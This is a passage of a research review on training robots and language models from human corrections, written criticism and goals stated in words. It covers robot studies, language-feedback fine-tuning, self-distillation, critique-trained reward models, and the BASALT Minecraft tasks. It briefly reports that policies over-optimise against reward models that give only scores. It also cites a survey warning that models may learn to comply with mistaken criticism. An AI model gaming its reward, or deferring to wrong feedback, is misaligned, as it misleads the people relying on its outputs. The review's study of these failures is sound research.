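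In simulations, the reward model learned faster from comments than from choices, and faster still when the program selected the recordings. Hirota and colleagues then asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and, separately, 20 choices between two recordings. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that the reward model currently scored highest.

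Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with comments than with choices. Each comment also took 11.3 per cent less time on average, including the typing, because people had only one recording to watch and didn't have to decide between two similar ones. Nine of the ten people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for choices. But eight found choices convenient, compared with six for comments.

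This is one of the few direct tests of corrections against pairwise comparisons, and the comments worked better. However, the pairs were random, so better-chosen pairs might have narrowed the gap. The comments also benefited from earlier training on 321 trajectories and about 500 sentences, which covered only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. If people can ask for more or less of each of these, a comment has six possible meanings and carries at most 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two options. The robot might not understand a comment about anything else.

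In a separate study with ten people, choosing the recordings deliberately led to slightly higher ratings than choosing them at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. People saw 20 of only 32 available recordings, so the two methods must have shown many of the same ones.

### Retraining the policy on spoken corrections

A robot can also learn from corrections without estimating a reward. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a two-armed robot to generate for itself the instructions that people had given it. The robot's high-level policy takes in camera images and outputs a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", about every four seconds. Its low-level policy turns the instruction into movements.

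A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a correction such as "move a bit to the left". The correction replaces the high-level policy's instruction, so the robot responds immediately. The program also saves the person's words with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it. Later it retrains the high-level policy on these examples and the original data, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. The coffee robot's high-level policy could learn this way to issue the instruction "farther from the laptop" whenever the cup gets close.

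Each evaluation had 20 trials. The table shows the gains in success rate over the original robot, in percentage points, across the stages of each task:

| Task | With live corrections | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| packing three objects into a small bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| filling a bag with trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Much of the benefit therefore remained after the person stopped helping. The high-level policy rarely issued corrections before retraining, but afterwards it would issue instructions to open the gripper wider before retrying a grasp, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag.

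Corrections can help only if the low-level policy can carry them out. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on recordings that included many small adjustments, and the data for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different instructions. The robot still failed often when a person corrected it live, and they concluded that further progress would require a better low-level policy.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that follows a much wider range of instructions. People talked it step by step through kitchen tasks missing from its robot training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A high-level policy trained on these sessions then ran the robot without a person. On five new tasks, it did roughly as well as the robot had with live coaching. This is closer to teaching than to correction, because the coach gives each step before the robot can get it wrong.

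An agent can even improve without a person correcting it. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a vision-language model describes what the robot is doing, and a program searches for wordings close to those descriptions that make the robot more successful than the original instruction does. Another model learns to produce the helpful wordings, with a safeguard against steering the robot unnecessarily in unfamiliar situations. This method can help a robot do a known task better, but it can't reveal that the owner wants something different.

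### How far should a correction reach?

"Farther from the laptop" might apply to this trip, to this laptop, to all electronics or to everything the robot ever carries. By default, methods that change a reward weight apply the new weight wherever the robot uses that reward. This is wrong if the owner pushed the arm aside only to reach for a pen.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage a correction can do when a robot reuses it too widely. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds the extra movement on later attempts at the same task, without any change to its policy.

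Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail without the correction, $\rho$ the share of those failures that it fixes, and $\beta$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\rho - (1-p)\beta$$

In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, the robot failed 9 of 50 attempts. The correction fixed 5 of those failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, so $\Delta$ was 5/50 − 8/50, a loss of 6 percentage points. The paper's main simulation result, 65 of 139 failures fixed on familiar tasks, counts only attempts that had already failed, so it leaves out this kind of harm. The 65 may also include failures that a simple retry would have fixed.

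Reusing a correction worked much better when the robot made the same mistake every time. After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real arm, it missed most of its grasps. They wrote one correction for each failing set of ten trials and applied it to all ten. Out of 30 trials, successes rose from 10 to 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new one. The same method never helped the robot fold a shirt, because it had no workable plan and extra movements could not supply one.

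The person's sense of size and timing seems to have mattered. GPT-5 mini was given the same simulated failures and wrote corrections in the same format, but none worked in up to ten attempts, though the researchers gave it only a simple prompt. They doubt that a stronger model would be enough on its own, and cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and misjudged heights and timing even when it seemed to understand the task.

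Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, have a language model decide what to keep from a correction and when to use it again. Applied to the coffee robot, their categories would look like this:

| Correction | What it concerns | When the robot reuses it |
|---|---|---|
| "Grip a bit lower" | a detail of the movement | same kind of task, similar-looking cup |
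| "Put the lid on first" | the task | similar tasks |
| "You can only hold one thing at a time" | the robot | always |
| "I prefer the blue mug" | the person | always |

Instructions to open two drawers may sound alike even though the handles need different grips, so the program also checks which stored object looks most like the new one. The system needed half as many corrections in the first round as one that wrote robot code directly, and few or none after two rounds. But the language model still has to guess which category a correction belongs to. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" could be a lasting preference, or it could apply only while the laptop is open.

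*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combined corrections from many people to find the parts that generalise. Twenty participants gave 224 comments on 20 simulated tasks. A language model removed details that applied to only one situation and looked for a broader lesson, so that "you hit the table while you were moving" could become a rule about keeping a safe height. The program also saved the code from successful attempts. Between sessions, the language model merged similar comments and deleted those that contradicted this code.

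On five new simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the next-best method. The merging step mattered because a correction from the wrong task can do harm. When the robot had to pour from a can, it succeeded every time with the merged notes. With the unmerged notes it retrieved irrelevant advice and succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. On a real arm, where people could keep correcting the robot during the test, the two methods' success rates were much closer, at 88 and 84 per cent. There were only five attempts per task.

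Whether the code works is a reasonable test of advice about how to open a door, since bad advice leaves the door shut, but it can't settle matters of taste. If one owner wants the cup kept well away from the laptop and another wants the shortest route, both routes deliver the coffee. To respect both preferences, the robot would have to record who gave each correction, but Christie and colleagues pooled everyone's comments.

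## How can written criticism train a language model?

A language model can use written criticism more directly than a robot can, because the criticism and the model's output are both text. A robot first has to translate a comment such as "farther from the laptop" into movement. Suppose a language model summarises a post by a woman who wonders whether to lend her brother money, and the summary leaves out that he never repaid the last loan. An annotator who writes "Mention that he never repaid the last loan" identifies both the problem and the fix, and a capable language model can revise the summary straight away.

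But a repaired summary helps only the person who reads it. The comment trains the model only if the model also writes better first drafts about other posts that nobody has commented on.

### Criticise, revise, imitate

One solution is to have the model imitate its own repaired outputs. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this Imitation learning from Language Feedback. They had published a first version in 2022. It works as follows:

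1. A language model writes an output, and a person writes a comment on it.
2. A model receives the output and the comment and writes several revisions.
3. A model selects the revision that best follows the comment.
4. Fine-tuning makes the original model more likely to produce the selected revision from the original request alone, without the comment.

The researchers tried this on summaries of posts from the website Reddit. Hired annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions per comment. The program then asked the same model, in five different wordings, whether each revision was an improvement, and kept the one with the highest average probability of "yes". Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions and had people compare its new summaries with summaries that the annotators had written themselves:

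| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human-written one |
|---|---|
| the model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| the same, with the best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

The gap between the revisions and the human-written summaries could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Matching the human-written summaries would still be a good result, because annotators need less effort to write a comment than a whole summary.

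The reward model in the last row learned from pairwise comparisons of summaries of the same 5,000 posts. Even without any comments, using it to pick the highest-scoring of 64 summaries from the first-draft model gave better results than any fine-tuned model that wrote a single summary. In this experiment, comparisons improved the summaries more than comments did, although the system had to write 64 summaries for each one it delivered. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that they provided partly different information.

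A further test measured how much of the improvement in the revisions came from the comments. People preferred a revision to the first draft 59.4 per cent of the time when the model was told only to improve the draft, 63.9 per cent when it also had the comment, and 69.1 per cent when the program also selected the best of five revisions. Much of the gain therefore required no human criticism. The comments mattered more for fixing the particular fault the annotator had noticed. Revisions fixed it 31 per cent of the time without the comment, 50 per cent with it, and 57 per cent with both the comment and selection.

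Only very large models could follow comments in 2023. When asked to delete up to three specified offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for a 6.7-billion-parameter version. The wording of the comments also seems to have mattered. In 2022 the researchers wrote the comments themselves, often stating what the new summary should include, and 100 comments were enough to beat the first-draft model, but 100 were not enough when hired annotators wrote more varied ones.

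### Criticism in training, none in use

By 2026 an eight-billion-parameter model could use criticism well enough for researchers to build criticism into reinforcement learning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the fact that a user wants a good answer on the first attempt, before any criticism. In their training loop, the model answers a question, a critic comments, and the model answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward both answers, but the model can then get a high total reward by following criticism well without improving its first answers.

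The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give the revised answer when shown only the original question. This resembles Imitation learning from Language Feedback, but self-distillation also trains on the revisions that turned out wrong, making them less likely.

The size of each adjustment comes from a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. The model writes a group of $N$ answers to the same question, and each answer's training signal is its reward minus the group's average:

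$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

A positive signal makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Applied to revised answers, however, this formula stops working when the criticism is good. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a group of eight correct revisions has an average of 1, so every signal is 0. When each revision is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a whole group produces no update is

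$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

For groups of eight and a success rate of 80 per cent after criticism, this is 17 per cent. At a success rate of 95 per cent, it is about 66 per cent ($0.95^8$, since the second term is negligible). The model would then learn nothing from two thirds of the groups, even if its first answers were nearly always wrong.

Song and colleagues fix this by subtracting the average reward of the first answers instead. Suppose two of the eight first answers were correct, so that their average is 0.25. The signals are then:

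| Revised answers | Minus the average of the revisions | Minus the average of the first answers |
|---|---|---|
| all eight correct | 0 for each | +0.75 for each |
| seven correct, one wrong | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.75 and −0.25 |

With this baseline, a group of correct revisions still produces an update unless all the first answers were correct too. In that case, the model has nothing left to learn from that question.

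A second complication is that the model wrote the revision with the criticism in its prompt, but training adjusts what it writes without the criticism. The exact correction multiplies each signal by the probability of the revision without the criticism divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the words, so small differences add up. For a 300-word revision, the ratio is about 0.002 if each word is 2 per cent less likely without the criticism, and about 380 if each is 2 per cent more likely. A few answers with large ratios would then dominate the training. Leaving out the correction makes the updates slightly wrong on average but much steadier, and in the experiments this worked better than either of two ways of capping the ratio.

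### Learning to predict the criticism

Song and colleagues' second method, feedback modelling, treats the comment itself as something to learn. After the model has answered, training also raises the probability that the model would write the critic's comment $c$, given the question $x$ and its answer $y$. The extra penalty is

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. In the example of the loan, the model would learn to produce "Mention that he never repaid the last loan" when it receives the post and its own faulty summary.

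Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict criticism improves a model's first answers, even though the model isn't practising answering, because both tasks use the same internal representation of the problem. A reward provides little to learn from while nearly all answers fail. At the start of training on one of their puzzles, only 3.4 per cent of answers were correct, or about one in 30. A comment arrives after every attempt, and to predict it the network has to represent what went wrong. The researchers support their explanation with a proof, but only for a simplified model early in training.

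In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model criticised an agent's own attempts and wrote the actions the agent should have taken. Agents trained on the criticism did better in every setting tested than agents trained on corrected actions alone.

A model that can predict criticism can also criticise its own answers. Song and colleagues had their model comment on its answers and revise them for up to five rounds. Its answers improved more than those of models that weren't trained to predict feedback, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

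### How much did the comments add?

The main experiment measured first answers only, with no criticism available. The first five rows of results below are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are an AI judge's scores out of 10:

| Test | Before training | GRPO on one answer | GRPO on both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| who is lying? (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
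| puzzles on grids of 0s and 1s | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench, stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

As the researchers had expected, rewarding both answers did not improve the first answer on two of the three types of puzzle. On the grid puzzles, however, it worked almost as well as their own methods. The gains are very large where the test resembles the training questions and modest elsewhere. For example, the writing model trained only on stories, and its advantage was much smaller on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of text.

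To test whether the content of the comments mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence marking the previous answer only as correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics. The model still had a second attempt, so the second attempt alone can't account for the gain.

The comments came from Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. The comments may therefore have taught the smaller model some of what the larger one had already learned about solving the problems. The correct-or-incorrect test does not separate this effect from the benefit of having a mistake pointed out.

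### When every answer in the group fails

GRPO's signal also vanishes when all the answers in a group are wrong, which is common on hard questions. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that uses criticism to restore the signal. GOLF puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt, with the critic's comment on each, and the model then writes a group of revisions. If every original answer failed but a revision succeeds, the program replaces one of the failures with that revision. In a group of eight, the average reward rises from 0 to 0.125, so the successful revision gets a signal of +0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125.

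Pooling the failed attempts lets the model combine what each one got right. One summary of the post about the loan might leave out the unpaid debt, and another might leave out the brother's new job. A revision based on both drafts and both comments could include both facts. GOLF also rewards the model for revising well, so that its later revisions become more useful.

In one set of experiments, an AI judge compared each chatbot answer with a reference answer and rewarded it for winning. Several methods used this kind of reward, which gives an unusually direct test of what criticism adds to comparisons. The figures are averages over six measures of chatbot quality:

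| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| comparisons only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| comparisons, plus criticism of single answers | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| comparisons, plus pooled criticism and failures (GOLF) | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Criticism of single answers added almost nothing here. GOLF's lead on Llama is large, but nearly half of it comes from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. The results table implies a 61 per cent gain over comparisons on that measure, but the paper's description of the training curves gives 12.7 per cent. The gain of about two points on Qwen looks more dependable.

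Training with comparisons alone took about 2.2 times as many steps as GOLF to reach the same quality. However, each GOLF step also includes a second group of answers, the revisions, so the reduction in total answers written is much smaller.

Written criticism can also train systems that recommend products to online shoppers. In *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an AI model plays the customer and writes a review of each suggestion. The recommender then revises its suggestion, and training uses both versions. Recommendations improved on three sets of Amazon reviews, and the simulated customer is not needed after training.

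### Scoring the original answer again

A model can also learn from criticism without writing a revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model go back over its original answer with the feedback in its prompt and calculate how likely each word now is. In one of their examples, a user asks for a short program that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model's program includes $n$ itself, and the feedback is "Don't include n." For each token $y_t$, a word or piece of a word, the training signal is

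$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that point. The mistake is in the "+ 1" that extends the range to $n$. Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.09. The signal there is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3, and training makes "+ 1" less likely. The rest of the program is about as likely as before, so its signal is close to 0. GRPO would have given every token in the failed program the same negative signal, including the correct ones.

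The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with error messages or failed tests as feedback. The model solved 48.8 per cent of problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2 per cent when trained with GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final result after writing a quarter as many answers. Fine-tuning on successful revised answers, much as in Imitation learning from Language Feedback, reached 42.7 per cent.

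The feedback included solutions as well as error messages. When the model had already solved a problem in another attempt, the program added that solution to the prompt. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 per cent with solutions alone, and 48.3 per cent with both.

This method depends on the model's ability to recognise its mistake once it has the feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for small models, and an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's signal helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably. The method's training signal comes from the model's own reading of the feedback, and nothing corrects a misreading, whereas Song and colleagues check each revision against the reward, so a revision based on a misreading gets a low score.

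Feedback can also help more when it addresses the model's own reasoning. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the model either a correct reference solution or a critic's comments on each step of its reasoning. The comments led to accuracy 5.27 percentage points higher than the solutions did, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. Their analysis suggests that the comments change only the tokens where the reasoning fails, whereas a reference solution may take a different approach and so disturb steps that were already right. These findings also make it less likely that criticism works merely by giving away the answer.

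*Does self-distillation improve reasoning? (2026)* later tested this method and a related one on programming, science, tool use and mathematics, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Most of them came from overfitting or from transferring reasoning habits the model already had, and the updates often pointed in a different direction from those that would have raised the expected reward.

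*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models (2026)* found that the method can harm models that reason at length before answering. These models benefit from trying one approach, doubting it and switching to another. The same model has less reason to explore when its prompt includes the answer or the feedback, so training it to match that version suppresses the points where its reasoning would have branched. Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter reasoning as an advantage. In one chemistry example, their model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model repeated itself over 5,549 tokens and answered incorrectly. Both findings can be true, because only some hesitation is useful.

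A practical advantage of the method is that it can use feedback people write anyway. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions (2026)* uses the user's next message in real conversations as feedback. If a user replies "shorter, please", the reply makes the long-winded parts of the previous answer less likely. If the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so it causes almost no update.

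Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, used a similar method to train its coding model Composer 2.5. It inserted a short hint at the point in a recording where the model went wrong, for instance just before it misused a tool, and trained the model towards what it would have written with the hint.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a survey, warns that models trained with the comments in their prompts may also learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. For example, if an annotator overlooked a sentence about the loan and asked for it to be added, a model rewarded only for complying would add it again, when it should point out that the sentence was already there.

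### Using criticism to train the reward model

In all of these methods, each comment applies to only one answer, so new answers need new comments. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) therefore uses criticism to train the reward model.

Their reward model is itself a language model, which writes an assessment of an answer and then gives it a score. The expert does the same, but with better judgement. Training alternates between two activities:

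1. The policy trains against the reward model's scores for a few hundred steps.
2. The expert assesses a sample of the policy's latest answers, and fine-tuning teaches the reward model to write assessments like the expert's.

The second step limits over-optimisation, much as collecting fresh comparisons does.

Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks whose answers no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. In both, the reward model started as a copy of the model being trained, and a version of Claude Opus, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert.

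They measured success against a costly alternative, in which the expert scores every answer during training. This takes on the order of 100,000 expert assessments and raised the expert's scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered, and how many times fewer expert assessments it needed:

| Reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
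|---|---|---|
| without the expert's criticism | 8% | 39% |
| criticism used to improve its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| fine-tuned on less criticism | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| fine-tuned on more criticism | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning clearly worked, but putting the criticism into the reward model's prompt, as worked examples or a written grading guide, was much less effective. For Haiku, it was no better than using no criticism. Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to criticise, such as those on which the reward model's scores varied most. When the criticism went into the prompt, this was no better than choosing answers at random.

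To test whether the expert's written comments helped, the researchers trained another reward model to predict only the expert's scores for stories, using as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. After each update, this model agreed well with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against the version trained on full assessments. A reward model trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

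This is good evidence that written assessments make a reward model harder to exploit. However, the score-only model not only lacked the criticism but also had to give a number without first writing out its reasoning, and that second change may explain some of the difference. The experiment also compared criticism with scores, not with pairwise choices. An AI expert gave all the assessments, and each method had only one or two training runs.

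### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also use criticism to improve the model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA, a method introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), runs a system on a few tasks and collects its outputs, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or unmet requirements. A language model then uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA keeps it as a candidate. It retains every prompt that scores best on at least one test case, because always revising the prompt with the best overall score tends to stop producing gains.

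The resulting prompts contain practical advice. For a system that answers questions by searching for documents in two stages, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into a page that explained, among other things, that the second search should look for the missing information rather than rephrase the question.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks and averaged 54.9 against 48.9. The exception was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where GEPA scored 32 and GRPO scored 38. GEPA ran the system about 3,900 times per task on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO raised the score by less than four points on four of the six tasks, so it was a weak baseline on those.

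*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) combines written criticism with pairwise comparisons. A language model proposes a new version of a text, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and explains its verdict. The model then uses all the explanations so far to propose the next version. The text can be a prompt, the code for a picture, or a chemical formula.

The formulas allowed a test of what the explanations add to the choices. The aim was to find molecules that would bind to a protein and also resemble a usable drug, according to simulation software. Average scores over six proteins were:

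| Feedback to the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| choice and explanation | 9.91 |
| choice only | 8.17 |
| none | 8.13 |
| explanations attached to the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

Choices alone were hardly better than no feedback, and misplaced explanations were worse than none. But the explanations contained chemical measurements, docking results and comparisons with known compounds, far more detail than a person would write in a comment.

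Rewriting text did much worse in the experiments on training weights. When Song and colleagues applied Feedback Descent to logic puzzles, it solved 5.5 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 5.8 per cent. On stories it scored 8.25, well above GRPO and not far below their own methods. Ye and Benton tested a prompt-rewriting method based on GEPA. It recovered none of the possible gain on stories and 25 per cent on research plans. The two papers' results on stories differ, perhaps because they used different models and judges.

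The failure on puzzles is easier to explain. A prompt can specify what users want or bring up a method the model already knows, but it probably can't supply a skill the model lacks. The lesson from the loan example, "Always mention earlier debts", fits in a prompt, but a model needs practice that changes its weights to solve logic puzzles reliably.

When a lesson fits in a few sentences, other models can use it too. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, a proprietary model whose weights they could not change. Its average score rose by nine points.

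## Can a goal written in words replace most of the feedback?

Most of the feedback described so far responds to something the agent has already done. The coffee robot's owner could instead write "bring the coffee safely" before the arm moves. The owner would state the goal once, a model that already understands language would fill in the details, and people would judge only what the words miss.

Much of the case for replacing most feedback with a written goal is in a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested giving the reward model an instruction along with the behaviour, so that one model could score many different tasks. They expected language-based rewards to carry over better to new situations, and in ways that people find easier to predict. Instructions could also reach the agent through a separate channel,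 which is easier to protect than a note that passes in front of its camera. An agent that has already learned concepts close to human intentions might also need far less feedback than one that starts from nothing.

People can also use words to rule out something that has never happened. For example, they can write "don't spill the coffee on the laptop" without first filming a spill.

### What "bring the coffee safely" leaves open

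The owner's instruction is clear enough for a helpful colleague, but it leaves at least six things undecided:

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cup go? | into the owner's hand | onto the desk |
| What has to stay safe? | people | people and the laptop |
| What if a chair is in the way? | push it aside | stop and ask |
| What if the cup is too full? | carry it slowly | pour some out |
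| How far from the laptop is far enough? | 5 centimetres | 20 centimetres |
| How long a delay is a lower risk worth? | a few seconds | as long as it takes |

These six questions have two equally likely readings each, which allows 64 different goals, or 6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose a language model can settle the first four from general knowledge with a justified confidence of 95 per cent. Each of those then has only 0.29 bits left. The last two depend on the owner's taste and still have a full bit each, so the total is about 3.1 bits. If the owner answers comparisons correctly 80 per cent of the time, the number of answers needed in the best case falls from about 22 to about 12.

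In this example, the model's knowledge replaces nearly half of the feedback. The rest is mostly about personal preference, which the model can't learn from reading about coffee.

### Goals that are easy to say and hard to score

In 2021 a group of researchers built a competition around goals of this kind. It was called BASALT, short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and it took place in the video game Minecraft. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, described four tasks in plain English and supplied no reward for any of them:

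- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen next to a village house and get a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, explained that a program able to grade these tasks could also serve as their reward function, which would defeat the purpose. People therefore graded the agents by pairwise comparison, whatever method a team had used for training. They watched videos of two agents and chose the better one, and a rating system turned the choices into scores.

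Minecraft suited the purpose because players pursue many different goals in it. Simpler test environments often reveal the goal. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earns about a third of an expert's score even if it receives the same reward at every step, because staying upright is most of the task.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first year. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the winning team, KAIROS, combined hand-written rules with an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The competition allowed ten hours of live human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used it. The third-placed team trained a reward model on comparisons that a program had labelled automatically, for instance by always preferring a human's clip to an agent's. The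 model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on every task, but training with it brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out. Distinguishing a person from a clumsy agent is probably too easy to teach a reward model much about the task itself.

For the second competition, the organisers supplied VPT, a model that had learned to play from a large collection of Minecraft videos. The scores below come from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*:

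| Agent or player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| winner (GoUp): scripts plus learned parts | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| imitation of human players | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS: imitation plus pairwise comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| the weaker of two human experts | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |

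KAIROS, which had won with scripts the year before, now learned a reward from people's choices and did no better than plain imitation. That is one entry built under a deadline, so it is weak evidence about comparisons in general. The competitions are also weak evidence about goals in words, because only the programmers read the task descriptions. Their agents learned from demonstrations, labels and code.

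### Steering a video-trained agent with a caption

The organisers had sketched an approach in which the agent itself would use the words. A model would learn from YouTube videos and their captions to predict the next frame, and a policy would learn to take actions that produce the predicted frames. A person would then write a caption for each task, such as one that might appear under a video of somebody building a waterfall, and the agent would act out the video that the model predicted from the caption.

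In early related work, *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) adapted VPT to follow short instructions, using about 2,000 labelled clips and 60 dollars of computing. Most of the training needed no labels, because a program picked a later moment in each recording and treated it as the goal the player had been pursuing. The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 simple tasks, such as chopping down a tree.

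It often ignored its instruction, however, and fell back on whatever players usually do. The researchers countered this by computing each action's score twice, with the goal and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f_{\text{with goal}} - \lambda\, f_{\text{without goal}}$$

Suppose the instruction is "chop a tree". Wandering scores 1.5 with the instruction and 1.8 without it, while chopping scores 1.2 with it and 0.7 without it. Using only the scores with the instruction, the agent would still tend to wander. At $\lambda = 3$, wandering scores 0.6 and chopping scores 2.7.

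Building the full sketch required better video models. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Mirror from two parts. A planner, trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video with automatically written captions, takes the recent frames and a text prompt and generates the next frames. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. It starts untrained and learns from the results of its own actions. Even a failed attempt gives it a correct example of which action led to which result. Random variation in its actions eventually produces the one the plan needs, and the planner always continues from the agent's current situation.

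On ten short tasks given only as text, Mirror succeeded 64 per cent of the time. It always chopped down the tree but never lit a cave. With the same planner and a second model trained only on random movements, the rate was 42 per cent, so carrying out the plan was part of the difficulty.

Mirror also attempted the four BASALT tasks:

| Task | Mirror | People |
|---|---|---|
| find a cave | 82% | 95% |
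| make a waterfall | 36% | 100% |
| build an animal pen | 0% | 95% |
| build a village house | 0% | 100% |

No earlier agent had made the waterfall through learned behaviour alone. But for these tests Ryu and colleagues first trained the planner further on videos of people doing each task, so the goal came from demonstrations rather than a caption. They also counted successes by objective criteria that didn't include the waterfall's beauty. So far the caption alone has worked for tasks that take about half a minute.

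### A reward that depends on the instruction

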